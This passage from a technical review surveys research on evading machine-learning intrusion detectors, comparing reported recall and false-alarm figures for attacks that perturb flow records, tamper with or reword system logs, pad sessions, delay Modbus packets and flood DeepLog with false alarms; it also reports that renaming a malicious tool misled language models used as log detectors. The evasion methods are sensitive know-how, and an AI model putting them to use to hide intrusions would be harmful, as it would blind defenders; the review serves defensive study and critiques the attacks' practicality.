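| Trained on | Tested on | XGBoost recall | XGBoost false-positive rate | RoBERTa recall | RoBERTa false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Same network, unaltered | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
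| UNSW-NB15 | Same network, evasion | 45.1% | 0.6% | 80.6% | 0.8% |
| UNSW-NB15 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 87.1% | 27.5% | 87.1% | 77.6% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | UNSW-NB15 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

For XGBoost trained on UNSW-NB15, evasion lowered recall by 55 points. Moving to a new network lowered it by only 13 points but multiplied the false alarms by almost fifty, which may be worse in practice. If one record in a thousand were an attack, 15% of XGBoost's alarms would be real on the original network, 7% under evasion and 0.3% on the new network. Swapping the training and test networks wiped out recall, even without evasion. Atif and Ali suspect that the detectors learned to recognise attacks by their volume, because CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains many floods of traffic and UNSW-NB15 has quieter attacks, but they didn't measure recall by type of attack.

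A random forest was used only in the tests on another network. When trained on UNSW-NB15, it detected between 58% and 84% of the attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, depending on the random seed, and flagged 37% to 49% of the harmless flows. When trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15, its F1 was at most 0.04.

RoBERTa resisted evasion better than XGBoost, but the attack was simple: it moves every attack record in a straight line towards the average harmless record, regardless of where the detector's boundary lies. XGBoost's F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.619 at $\varepsilon=0.2$, recovered to 0.820 at 0.4 and dropped again to 0.655 at 0.7. The recovery offers no protection, because an attacker allowed to go as far as 0.4 could stop at 0.2. The average harmless record isn't necessarily typical of harmless traffic, since a few enormous connections can pull it far from the rest. RoBERTa still flagged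 the attack records when they had all been moved fully to that average. Atif and Ali expect that moving each attack towards a similar harmless record would work better.

The loss on another network also depends heavily on which fields the detector uses. With 36 features, XGBoost's F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was 0.05. After the researchers removed seven of these, including packet lengths and some TCP fields that might reveal which laboratory machine had sent the traffic, F1 rose to 0.81. On the original network, F1 was 0.997 with both sets. The researchers chose the smaller set because it did best on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so the 0.81 is probably higher than it would be on a network that played no part in the choice.

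## Experiments on system logs: inserting, removing and rewording messages

An attacker who can intercept log entries on their way to a detector can hide almost all anomalies from it. In a 2021 experiment, such an attack changed fewer than one entry in ten, yet cut the recall of DeepLog, a well-known detector, from 91% to about 11% on one set of logs and from 100% to zero on another. Most intruders can't edit logs that way. Adding ordinary messages does much less damage, lowering recall from 100% to 93.5% in a 2026 test of a different detector.

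Most of these experiments use HDFS, where recall is the share of failed sessions, not of intrusions, that the detector flags.

### Why attacks on flow records don't carry over

A log parser matches each message to a template, so an attacker can only insert, remove or replace whole messages, or reword them so that the parser assigns a different template. The attacker can't change a template by a small amount, the way they can reduce a connection's size by a few bytes.

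Herath, Yang and Yan (2021), in *Real-Time Evasion Attacks against Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection from Distributed System Logs*, point out two further difficulties for the attacker. The detector processes entries as they arrive, so the attacker can't change earlier entries and has to deal with the current one before knowing what comes next. Each entry is also context for later ones, so a change that prevents one alarm may cause another a few messages later.

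Trying every combination of edits takes too long. The HDFS logs have 29 templates, so the attacker has 30 choices for each entry, which are to delete it, replace it with one of the 28 other templates, or leave it alone. A window of ten entries has about $6\times10^{14}$ combinations.

### DeepLog's rule

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a sequence detector that uses a neural network with a memory of recent inputs. The detector takes the last $h$ log templates and gives every known template a probability of coming next. Du and colleagues trained it only on logs of normal operation, so it needs no examples of attacks.

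Several different messages may be normal at the same point. A program that is trying to reach another machine may log that it is still waiting or that it has connected. DeepLog therefore accepts a message if its template is among the $g$ most likely ones and raises an alarm otherwise. (Some papers write $k$ for this number, but it has nothing to do with the $k$ in kNN.)

Suppose that after two failed logins and a successful one, the network gives these probabilities for the next message:

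| Next message | Probability | Accepted if $g=2$ | Accepted if $g=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session opened | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Session closed | 6% | Yes | Yes |
| Failed password | 3% | No | Yes |
| New user account created | 1% | No | Yes |

If an intruder creates an account at this point, the resulting log message triggers an alarm with $g=2$ but passes with $g=4$. A larger $g$ means fewer false alarms but more missed anomalies. Herath and colleagues used $g=9$ for their HDFS logs, so nearly a third of the 29 templates passed at every step.

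In the experiments below, a session counts as anomalous if any message in it raises an alarm. This makes evasion harder, because every message has to pass, but it also makes longer normal sessions more likely to be flagged by mistake. If each message in a normal session has an independent 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 2.5% in a session of 25 messages and 26% in a session of 300.

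DeepLog has a second check, which compares a message's variable values and the time since the previous message with what it learned from normal operation. The attacks described here target only the template check.

### Invented login records

In *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning Cyber Defenses Using Log Data*, Steverson, Mullin and Ahiskali (2020) attacked a detector for authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each line records the time of one login or logoff, the users and computers involved, the type of login and whether it succeeded. The detector predicts each word of a line from the words before it and gives the line a high anomaly score if its words are hard to predict.

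The attacker in this experiment has a copy of the detector and can submit lines to get their scores, but doesn't know its internals or have its training data. Steverson and colleagues trained a second neural network to write log lines with low anomaly scores. It started from a small sample of lines logged about six weeks later, with each column shuffled so that users no longer matched their computers, and then learned by trial and error.

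They measured the result by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen invented line gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives 0.5. At the start, it was above 0.99. The experiment covered six versions of the detector with different levels of dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step:

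| Dropout | AUC for real attacks, no evasion | AUC for invented lines, after the attacker's training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.991 | 0.165 |
| 10% | 0.992 | 0.272 |
| 30% | 0.992 | 0.329 |
| 50% | 0.990 | 0.277 |
| 70% | 0.987 | 0.422 |
| 90% | 0.933 | 0.680 |

The detector without dropout scored an invented line as less suspicious than a real one about 83% of the time. Only the detector with 90% dropout still did better than guessing, and it was the worst at finding the real attacks that a team of testers had carried out on the laboratory's network.

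These figures don't measure how many attacks would get through, because the invented lines don't describe attacks. The network could generate any line that scored well, but an intruder needs one that records a particular login from a particular machine. Steverson and colleagues didn't test whether their method can produce such a line. Even if it can, the intruder would have to carry out the login it describes, which may require someone else's password.

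The attack also needed roughly 40 million scores from the model, with 100,000 training steps and 50 trial completions for each word. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model could get that many, but the laboratory's whole network produced only four to eight million log lines a day.

Even without evasion, a classifier with an AUC of 0.992 ranks, on average, 0.8% of ordinary lines as more suspicious than a real attack. On a day with six million ordinary lines, that is 48,000 lines.

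### LAM: changing entries as they pass

Herath and colleagues built Log Anomaly Mask (LAM), an attack that works under the real-time limits they had described. LAM sits between the parser and the detector and tests each new entry on a substitute detector. If the substitute raises no alarm, LAM leaves the entry alone. Otherwise, it deletes the entry or replaces it with another template.

A neural network makes that choice, after being trained on 50 anomalous sessions. In training, it scored 1 point for leaving an entry unchanged without causing an alarm and half a point for avoiding an alarm by changing the entry, and it lost a point for every alarm. It learned to change as little as possible and to account for the effect of each change on later entries. Each decision took less than a millisecond. A brute-force search took almost 13 hours per HDFS session on average, with the researchers stopping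 any search that hadn't finished after 24 hours.

They attacked DeepLog and an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a window of entries and then tries to reconstruct it. Unusual windows are hard to reconstruct, so a large error raises an alarm. Besides HDFS, they used logs from DATAVIEW, a system that runs scientific computations, with artificial anomalies in which someone had altered the sequence of steps to manipulate the results. The table shows recall when the substitute was the detector itself (white-box), a separately trained model of the same type, or a model of the other type:

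| Logs | Detector | No attack | Detector itself | Same type | Other type | Entries changed per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | DeepLog | 91% | 11% | 41% | 73% | 1.6 of 25 |
| HDFS | Autoencoder | 99.97% | 40% | 52% | 54% | 3.1 of 25 |
| DATAVIEW | DeepLog | 100% | 0% | about 0% | 67% | 3.2 of 37 |
| DATAVIEW | Autoencoder | 100% | 13% | about 13% | 27% | 4.6 of 37 |

(Herath and colleagues give many of these results as reductions, which the table treats as percentage points.)

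DeepLog's performance falls the most when the attacker has the model, but DeepLog withstands the attack better than the autoencoder when the attacker has to use a substitute of the other type. LAM alters a session only where the substitute raises an alarm, so if the real detector flags a different entry, that entry stays unchanged and the session is still caught. However, keeping the model type secret would hardly have helped the autoencoder on HDFS, where recall was 54% with the wrong type of substitute and 52% with the right one.

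LAM changes the log without changing the activity it records, so it is closer to log tampering than to evasion in the usual sense, although it uses machine learning to keep the tampering small. Anyone with this much access could also delete all of a session's entries. The researchers measured stealth by the share of entries changed and didn't test whether a consistency check would detect, for example, a log in which the system deletes a data block it never received.

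The difference between changing the record of an activity and changing the activity itself matters even more for detectors that track what a program does. *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (2025) warns that applying LAM or a 2023 successor to malware may break it by deleting or replacing steps. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) therefore only inserts extra steps. At an insertion rate of 40%, DeepLog's F1 score fell from 98.7% to 75.3%.

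### Rewording messages

*LogBug* (2020) attacks the parser. If a reworded message no longer matches its template, the detector gets the wrong input, however good its model is. The attack rewords messages in real time and requires no knowledge of how the parser works. It greatly reduced the accuracy of five parsers on logs from five systems, including Linux, Android and the Apache web server.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Attacks to Log-based Anomaly Detection*, tested how two methods of altering log messages affect detectors. One adds, removes or replaces keywords to make a message look less serious while keeping it close to the original. The other replaces the beginning of a message with the beginning of a low-risk template. The researchers compared both methods with six simpler edits, such as misspelling words or repeating messages.

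They trained five detectors on the first 80% of the HDFS logs and altered part of the rest. Three of the detectors, LogCluster, a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression, count templates. DeepLog uses their order, and LogRobust uses both their order and the meaning of their words. These are the F1 scores:

| Change to the logs | LogCluster | SVM | Logistic regression | DeepLog | LogRobust |
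|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Words swapped | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Words removed | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Words misspelled | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Messages deleted | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Messages shuffled | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Messages repeated | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
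| Warnings reworded, keywords | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Warnings reworded, beginnings | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Shuffling has no effect on the three detectors that count templates, because the counts stay the same. Replacing the beginnings of warnings reduced every detector's performance at least as much as any other edit did. On logs from OpenStack, a cloud platform, it lowered DeepLog's F1 from 0.95 to 0.82 and the support vector machine's from 0.64 to 0.44.

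Huang and colleagues conclude that detectors rely more on the wording of messages than on their sequence, but the experiment doesn't quite support this because the attacks also differed in which messages they changed. The six simple edits changed a random 5% of messages, whereas the other two attacks reworded every warning, about 6% of the total. Warnings are probably the most informative messages in the log, so deleting them might have done just as much damage. Among the random edits, removing words and deleting whole messages both lowered F1 by three points on average, while swapping or misspelling words lowered it by seven.

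With LogRobust as the detector, replacing the beginnings of warnings lowered F1 by 15 points when the parser was Spell, but by only 8 points when it was Drain. Spell groups messages by the longest sequence of words they share, which rewording disrupts. The more effective attacks were easier to notice. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, logs with replaced beginnings differed from the originals by 0.41, and those with repeated messages by 0.11.

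F1 doesn't show whether a detector missed more anomalies or raised more false alarms. The random edits presumably affected normal as well as anomalous sessions, so they could have caused both kinds of error.

### Two extra messages and a flood of false alarms

Orsini, Han and Viet Triem Tong (2023), in *Unleashing the Beast*, attacked DeepLog with the opposite goal of triggering false alarms to discredit the detector. Their attacker inserts messages into normal sessions. The attack comes from their earlier framework AdvCat, which searches for the best message to insert and the best place for it. The attacker knows every message that can occur in the log and can query DeepLog for its confidence, but doesn't know the model.

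On HDFS, with $g=5$, they attacked 40% of the windows in each session and inserted at most two messages per window. They compared three search methods:

| Search method | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after | Recall after | Queries, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random greedy search | 0.4% | 15.2% | 99.8% | 324 |
| Exhaustive greedy search | 0.4% | 20.0% | 99.8% | 570 |
| Bandit search | 0.4% | 36.7% | 99.8% | 69 |

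(A bandit search spends most of its queries on the options that have worked best so far.)

Orsini and colleagues report that false alarms increased 30 to 50 times. That fits the two greedy searches, while the bandit search increased them about 90-fold. Recall didn't change, but precision fell sharply. The F1 scores they report for the random greedy search imply a drop in precision from about 84% to 12%.

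The inserted messages can be routine. In one example, HDFS normally logs that it has received two blocks of data and then that it has added them to its index. The attack inserts a copy of the index message after the message for the first block, where DeepLog doesn't predict it.

The limit of two inserted messages applies to each window. A session of 25 messages contains 15 overlapping windows of 11, so the attack may try six of them and insert up to 12 messages, although it stops at the first alarm. One alarm is enough to flag a session, so causing false alarms is much easier than hiding a real anomaly, which requires every message to pass. Raising $g$ made DeepLog more resistant to this attack, but it would also let more of an intruder's messages through.

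Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted messages might not appear in a real attack. An intruder can make HDFS write an index message by storing a block, but HDFS then also writes the messages that normally come before it. To insert one message alone in the right place, the intruder would probably have to forge it.

### Hiding one message among many

Some detectors summarise a session as an average, which an attacker can dilute with ordinary activity. Suppose a detector scores each suspicious message 1 and each ordinary message 0, and flags any session whose average is at least 0.1. It flags a session with one suspicious message among five, because the average is 0.2. If the attacker adds 45 ordinary messages, the average falls to 0.02 and the session passes.

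Weighting rare messages more heavily helps. If the suspicious message has a weight of 5 and each ordinary one a weight of 1, the averages are

$$\frac{5}{5+4}=0.56\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{5}{5+49}=0.09$$

The longer session still passes, but only narrowly. Adding six ordinary messages to the original five is enough to evade the detector without weights, but the attacker has to add 42 when weights are used. A detector that counts templates could avoid the problem, because the count for the suspicious template is 1 in both sessions. DeepLog checks messages one at a time, so padding doesn't dilute its alarms either, but a well-placed insertion can still change what it predicts next.

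The NLLog detector (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average of this kind. It turns each log template into a short sentence that says who did what and how serious it was. A small language model converts each sentence into 384 numbers, and NLLog averages these over the session, giving more weight to sentences with rare words. A tree ensemble then classifies the average. The researchers mostly used LightGBM, but also tried random forests and XGBoost.

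One experiment padded anomalous sessions with ordinary messages. At 50% padding, recall on HDFS fell from 100% to 93.5%, so the detector missed about 220 more of the 3,368 anomalous sessions. The false-positive rate stayed near 0.01%. On BGL, recall was about 96% without padding and stayed above 92% with it.

This attack is mild. If 50% padding means one extra message for every two originals, it reduces the weight of the suspicious messages by at most about a third, compared with more than 80% in the weighted example above. The test does not show what would happen at ten times the original length, and Ndichu and colleagues call the design inherently vulnerable to flooding. The HDFS baseline is also too favourable because it comes from a random split.

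To help analysts, NLLog also ranks the messages that contributed most to an alarm. On BGL, the top 15 included a truly anomalous message in every session without padding and in 90% of sessions with 25% or 50% padding. All the published percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests that the researchers checked only ten sessions.

Averaging also discards the order of messages. Ndichu and colleagues therefore exclude attacks in which every message is normal and only the order is unusual, and they recommend running a sequence detector alongside NLLog.

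### A language model as the detector

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*From Alerts to Intelligence*, 2025) built SHIELD, which uses a large language model to investigate logs of what programs do on a computer. A smaller model first picks out periods that look unusual. SHIELD then collects the suspicious events and their context, adds a profile of normal behaviour, and asks the language model to identify the programs, files and connections involved in an attack.

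A robustness test of SHIELD added between 1,000 and 4,000 fake events to logs from CADETS, part of a US military research exercise with simulated attacks. The fake events made malicious programs and files interact with their surroundings more like harmless ones do. With 1,000 fake events, the results did not change. With 4,000, SHIELD found 14 malicious items instead of 15, and false alarms rose from 0 to 3.

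Adding events to the logs reduced SHIELD's recall from 32% to 30% and its precision from 100% to 82%. The researchers call SHIELD robust, but it had missed 32 of the 47 malicious items before any events were added. A detector that finds only the most obvious third of an attack may lose little recall when events are added, because it already misses the harder cases. The attack also comes from research on detectors that analyse logs as graphs of connected programs and files, and was not designed for SHIELD, which processes logs as text.

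Their preliminary tests show that renaming a malicious program is a simpler way to mislead a language model. When they gave several models logs containing WinBrute.exe, a known tool for stealing passwords, all of them reported it. In the CADETS exercise, the attackers had renamed their tool to a meaningless string of letters, and the models overlooked it. Renaming a file requires no access to the log, because the operating system accurately records the new name.

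### Who can write to the log?

Du and colleagues assume that an attacker can't tamper with the log or change the programs that write it. Ndichu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues make similar assumptions, while LAM works only if they are false. A log that nobody can alter would stop some of these attacks but not others:

| Attack | What the attacker has to do | Does trusted logging prevent it? |
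|---|---|---|
| Deleting or replacing entries (LAM) | Intercept entries before they reach the detector | Yes |
| Rewording warnings | Change the fixed text of messages | Yes |
| Writing login records that look normal | Forge the records or carry out the logins | Only the forgery |
| Causing false alarms (AdvCat) | Forge messages or trigger them at the right moment | Only the forgery |
| Padding a session | Do ordinary things in the same session | No |
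| Renaming a tool | Choose a different file name | No |

Trusted logging is hard to achieve. Herath and colleagues note that even when the connection between two machines is encrypted, malware can change log entries on the machine that collects them before they leave, or on the detector's machine after they arrive. Protection has to start at the program that writes a message and continue until the message reaches the detector. In a large distributed system, this means managing another set of cryptographic keys.

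Sun and colleagues point to tamper-evident logging, which reveals later changes to stored entries. An intruder who already controls the program that writes the entries can still record false ones. Ndichu and colleagues suggest comparing logs from several machines, since an intruder who controls one may be unable to alter another's record of the same connection.

A detector that keeps learning from a log can be misled even if the log is accurate. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker who influences the unlabelled log could change the detector's vocabulary and word weights before it scores anything. The attacker might need only ordinary activity to do this, because a message that occurs often no longer counts as rare. When Ndichu and colleagues contaminated the data NLLog uses to compute its weights, F1 fell by only 0.02 points on HDFS and 0.2 on BGL, but the estimated probability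 of an anomaly changed by as much as 0.78 for a single session. Keeping the weights from a clean period restored the original scores.

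## Tests with altered traffic, altered commands and enterprise logs

Altered traffic can evade log classifiers as thoroughly as edited features can. In a 2026 test on industrial control traffic, delaying the malicious packets cut a random forest's recall from 92% to 1%, although the attacker knew nothing about the classifier's settings or training data. However, researchers seldom check that an altered attack still causes harm, and many records in feature-level experiments describe connections that can't exist.

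Researchers evaded 129 of 292 widely used detection rules for enterprise logs by rewriting commands. They also built a classifier that catches most of the rewritten commands, but nobody has tested it against commands written to evade it.

### Records that no connection could produce

An attack that changes only the byte count in a firewall log can easily produce an impossible record. The allowed connection in the example log sent 1,200 bytes in 9 packets. A standard Ethernet packet holds about 1,500 bytes, so nine can carry at most about 13,500. Each TCP packet also needs at least 40 bytes of headers, so nine must total at least 360.

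An intruder also has no direct control over some of the fields. This is how the fields of the public firewall file look to an intruder who controls one machine inside the network:

| Control | Fields | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Can set freely | Source port | The intruder's own machine picks it |
| Can raise easily | Bytes sent, packets sent, elapsed time | Pad the data, split it into more packets, wait before closing the connection |
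| Can change only at a cost | Bytes sent, packets sent and elapsed time, downwards | The same theft then needs more connections or more time |
| | Destination port | The other machine has to offer the service on that port |
| | Bytes received, packets received | The other machine decides what to send back, though the intruder can request more or less |
| Cannot set | Translated ports, action | The firewall writes them |
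| Follow from other fields | Total bytes, total packets | They are sums of the two directions |

An intruder who sends stolen files to their own server controls both ends of the connection, so they can also choose the destination port and the size of the replies.

Many feature-level experiments now include some of these limits. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) allows changes to only 42 features that an attacker could influence, such as the number, size and timing of outgoing packets. After each change, the method rounds whole-number features, keeps values within the range of the training data and puts every minimum, mean and maximum back in order. Even with these limits, a budget of 0.05 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale lets the median feature grow by 18%, which would add about 1,080 bytes to a 6,000-byte connection.

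Such repairs make a record plausible but don't show that anyone could send the traffic it describes. Atif and Ali concede this about their own attack, which moved attack records towards the average harmless record. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) implies that the timing changes made by PANDA, a published attack, are lost in conversion back into a packet recording, and treats this as a limit on the practical threat.

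### Edited features compared with altered packets

Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, counted how many edited records contained contradictory values. Their detector was a neural network trained on UNSW-NB15, with 49 inputs describing timing and volume. It detected 4,788 of 4,937 denial-of-service records. They then used FGSM and PGD to change each input by up to a tenth of its range.

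Their checks covered simple relationships within a record. Two fields that hold the same byte total must agree, for example, and the mean packet length must lie between the shortest and the longest. A flow without replies must have zeros in all its reply fields. Every unaltered record passed. The last column below subtracts the contradictory records from the successful evasions:

| Features edited | Method | Evaded detection | Evaded without a contradiction |
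|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.4% | 60.2% |
| | PGD | 60.0% | 26.2% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 0.9% |
| | PGD | 81.3% | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 0.9% |
| | PGD | 80.8% | 0.1% |

When PGD edited the volume features, 3,895 records evaded the detector, but only one of them was free of contradictions.

This probably understates what a careful attacker could do. Both methods edit each input separately, so two copies of the same byte total almost always end up different, and the checks allow only tiny differences. An attacker who kept the copies equal might still evade the detector. For timing, the table probably overstates what an attacker could do, because only one of the checks involves timing features and the edited records may contain contradictions that nobody looked for.

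The researchers also changed the timing and length of packets before computing the features. None of the resulting records failed a check, as expected, because the software calculates both copies of a total from the same packets. The researchers don't report how many of these records evaded the detector. Changing the timing can regroup packets into different flows, so they couldn't match the altered records to the originals. The comparison therefore shows that direct edits produce impossible records, but not how much less effective altered packets would be at evading the detector.

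### Delaying and padding industrial traffic

In *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues (2026) measured recall after altering packets. Modbus TCP is a protocol that control panels use to read and set values on industrial devices. It has no authentication or encryption.

They used recordings from a simulated electrical substation, with attacks launched from a device outside the industrial network, or from an operator's control panel or a field device inside it. For each attack source, they trained a decision tree, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on flow records, leaving out addresses and ports. Each test set had 200,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious records.

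The simulated attacker knows that a classifier is watching but not which features it uses, and never sees its verdicts. The attacker can only delay malicious packets or pad them with zero bytes. The researchers made these changes in the recordings and ran the same feature extraction again. A delay took up either a random part of the gap before the next packet or nearly all of it, and padding affected either half of the malicious packets or all of them. The table shows recall:

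| Attacker's position | Classifier | Unaltered | Random delay | Full delay | Half padded | All padded | Full delay, all padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside device | Decision tree | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 37.2% | 27.0% | 23.5% |
| | Random forest | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Boosted trees | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 52.0% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Control panel | Decision tree | 84.4% | 29.2% | 27.1% | 64.5% | 69.0% | 77.9% |
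| | Random forest | 83.0% | 24.7% | 21.6% | 70.2% | 78.6% | 82.3% |
| | Boosted trees | 78.1% | 20.8% | 18.3% | 36.2% | 41.8% | 19.6% |
| Field device | Decision tree | 90.5% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 40.9% | 10.8% | 61.9% |
| | Random forest | 92.1% | 16.3% | 1.2% | 36.8% | 3.4% | 27.3% |
| | Boosted trees | 94.8% | 15.8% | 0% | 35.7% | 0% | 34.8% |

Recall fell below 50% in 31 of the 45 tests. The random forest was no more robust than the other two classifiers. It missed every attack from the outside device when all malicious packets were padded.

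The results also show that a blind attacker depends heavily on luck. Delays had no effect from the outside device but worked very well from the control panel, where padding had little effect on the forest. Combining the two changes sometimes undid the benefit of one. From the control panel, the forest caught 21.6% of the delayed attacks but 82.3% of those that were both delayed and padded. Padding may have moved the delayed records back into a region that the trees had learned to label "attack". This seems likelier than Galli and colleagues' suggestion that the combination resembles the normal variation of legitimate traffic, because such a resemblance should make attacks harder to catch.

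Accuracy alone would have understated the damage. Before the attack, the forest's precision for the field device was 94.7%, which implies about 515 false alarms. If the number of false alarms stayed the same under full delay, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 95.0%, while precision fell to about 19%.

Galli and colleagues say that the altered packets keep their malicious function, but they infer this from rules they imposed and did not test it on devices. They kept the packets in order, respected the maximum message length, corrected the length fields and discarded malformed messages. Some write requests state both how many registers they cover and how many bytes follow, so a device that compares the two could still reject a padded request. The full delay also requires knowing when the next packet will arrive, which a recording shows but a live attacker would have to predict. The regular rhythm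 of Modbus traffic would make that prediction easier.

### Moving packets across a time window

In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) changed only the timing of packets, again without querying the detector. Their detectors divided each flow into two-second windows and computed five features for each window, including the number of packets and bytes. Delaying a packet from 1.9 to 2.1 seconds into the flow moves it to the next window and changes the features of both windows.

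The attack shifted packet timing by at most one second, and never by more than the flow's usual variation. Its success against a random forest depended almost entirely on the type of malicious traffic. On recordings from the ToN-IoT network, it hid less than 1% of the previously detected windows for floods, scans and password attacks, 6% for ransomware and 22% for backdoors. On a newer industrial data set, it hid 29% of such windows for password guessing and 79% to 87% for denial-of-service attacks that slowly tie up connections with few packets.

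The highest figures partly reflect how the researchers count. If all the packets leave a window, no record of it remains, and the researchers count it as evaded. But those packets move to a neighbouring window, where they may still cause an alarm. The researchers also calculate a success rate that excludes the emptied windows. Accuracy is again a poor indicator of evasion. For the slow denial-of-service attacks, it was still 91% when 79% of the previously detected windows had disappeared or passed as harmless.

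### A transfer attack that changes three fields

In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) used two collections of traffic from connected devices, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT, and gave half of each to the defender and half to the attacker. Both sides trained kNN, random forest, decision tree and XGBoost models on 13 flow fields. All the models had precision and recall above 90% on unaltered traffic.

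The attacker changes only the duration, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent. Totals and rates follow from these, and the ports, the protocol and everything the other side sends stay fixed. For each chosen field $f$, the attack moves the malicious value $x_f$ towards the harmless average $\mu_f$:

$$x'_f=x_f+c\,t\,(\mu_f-x_f),\qquad t=1,2,\ldots,10$$

The constant $c$ sets the step size. With $c=0.1$, a 2-second connection becomes one second longer at each step if the harmless average is 12 seconds. The method tries all seven combinations of the three fields at every step, corrects values outside the permitted range and stops as soon as the attacker's substitute model labels the record harmless. The attacker then tries the record on the defender's model.

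In effect, this is Atif and Ali's straight-line attack with fewer fields and an early stop.

Detection rates fell to about half for three of the four classifiers. The table shows the range across the four types of substitute model, then the averages without and with a defence:

| Defender's classifier | Range, no defence | Average, no defence | Average, filter with weighted average | Average, filter with Dempster-Shafer rule |
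|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 47–51% | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest | 49–56% | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 50–55% | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 53–69% | 64% | 70% | 74% |

kNN did worst, though only slightly. It hardly mattered whether the attacker's substitute was also kNN. The averages also hide large differences between attacks. XGBoost's detection of distributed denial-of-service attacks fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT, and all four classifiers went from catching over 90% of backdoor traffic to under 10%.

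Small changes in duration were often enough. On ToN-IoT, the average change ranged from 0.1 to 1.05 seconds, depending on the type of attack. The public firewall file records elapsed time in seconds, so many changes this small might not show up in such a log. An attacker would then need to add longer delays or change the packet and byte counts.

The defence is a filter of 13 small classifiers in front of the detector. Each classifier uses one field to estimate whether someone has altered the record. The filter gives more weight to classifiers that did well on separate evaluation data. It combines their estimates either as a weighted average or by the Dempster-Shafer rule, which multiplies the evidence and so reinforces estimates that agree.

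The filter raised average detection by 6 to 19 points, but the best result was only 74%. In one case, with the weighted average, the decision tree's detection of records made with a random forest substitute fell from 50% to 39%. Debicha and colleagues trained the filter on records produced by the same attack, so it may do worse against a different one. They also report no false-positive rate for it, so the extra detections may come with many false alarms.

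The paper explains how an attacker could delay, pad or withhold packets, but its experiment changes the three numbers and adjusts the fields that depend on them, without replaying any packets. Withholding packets from a real connection could change the replies, which the method keeps fixed, or stop the attack from working.

### Is evasion impractical?

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed attacks published since 2022 and concluded that most assume powers an outsider wouldn't have. They don't claim that evasion is harmless. They identify three routes with some chance of success: blind changes to packets, inferring the detector's behaviour from clues such as response times, and training a substitute on similar data.

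Their most basic premise, that an outsider can't edit the feature vector or query the detector, is hard to dispute. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe the detector as one of the best-protected parts of a network, and point out that an intruder who controls it doesn't need to evade it. For most intruders, the premise rules out Square Attack and HopSkipJump. But Galli and colleagues' attacker needed neither queries nor access to the features.

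elShehaby and Matrawy also argue that an attacker doesn't know which features the detector uses, so a change to a packet may have no effect on its input. The defender can exploit this by choosing features that are hard to alter. That works better with eighty flow features than with a firewall log like the public file, where most of the usable fields are ports, volumes and duration. An attacker can read the manufacturer's documentation and guess which of these matter.

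Features that depend on one another are hard to change, as the contradictory records in Espindola and colleagues' experiment show, but an attacker may not need to change many of them. Debicha and colleagues changed three fields directly and halved the detection rate of most classifiers. Their result depends on a substitute trained on data from the same laboratory network. elShehaby and Matrawy had objected that an earlier attack by some of the same researchers assumed access to half of the target's training data, and the 2026 experiment divides its data in the same way. An intruder with less similar data would probably do worse.

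Blind changes avoid that requirement, but elShehaby and Matrawy warn that they may make an attack easier to detect. In the Modbus tests, recall never rose above its unaltered level. It stayed close to that level in several cases, though, so a blind attacker can't count on success. That may not matter much to an intruder who has many attempts and doesn't fear an alarm, but a method that works two times out of three is risky for one who must remain hidden throughout.

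Their strongest argument is that researchers rarely test whether the altered traffic still does harm. Neither the Modbus study nor Debicha and colleagues' experiment tested this, so some of the traffic that evaded detection may have been harmless.

### Retraining and yesterday's attack

elShehaby and Matrawy add that a regularly retrained detector is a moving target. To test this, they divided CSE-CIC-IDS2018 by day and retrained three detectors daily on samples from all the days so far. They gave the attacker full knowledge of one day's model and then used the resulting attacks against that model and its two successors. The retraining data contained no altered records. These are the recall figures for PGD:

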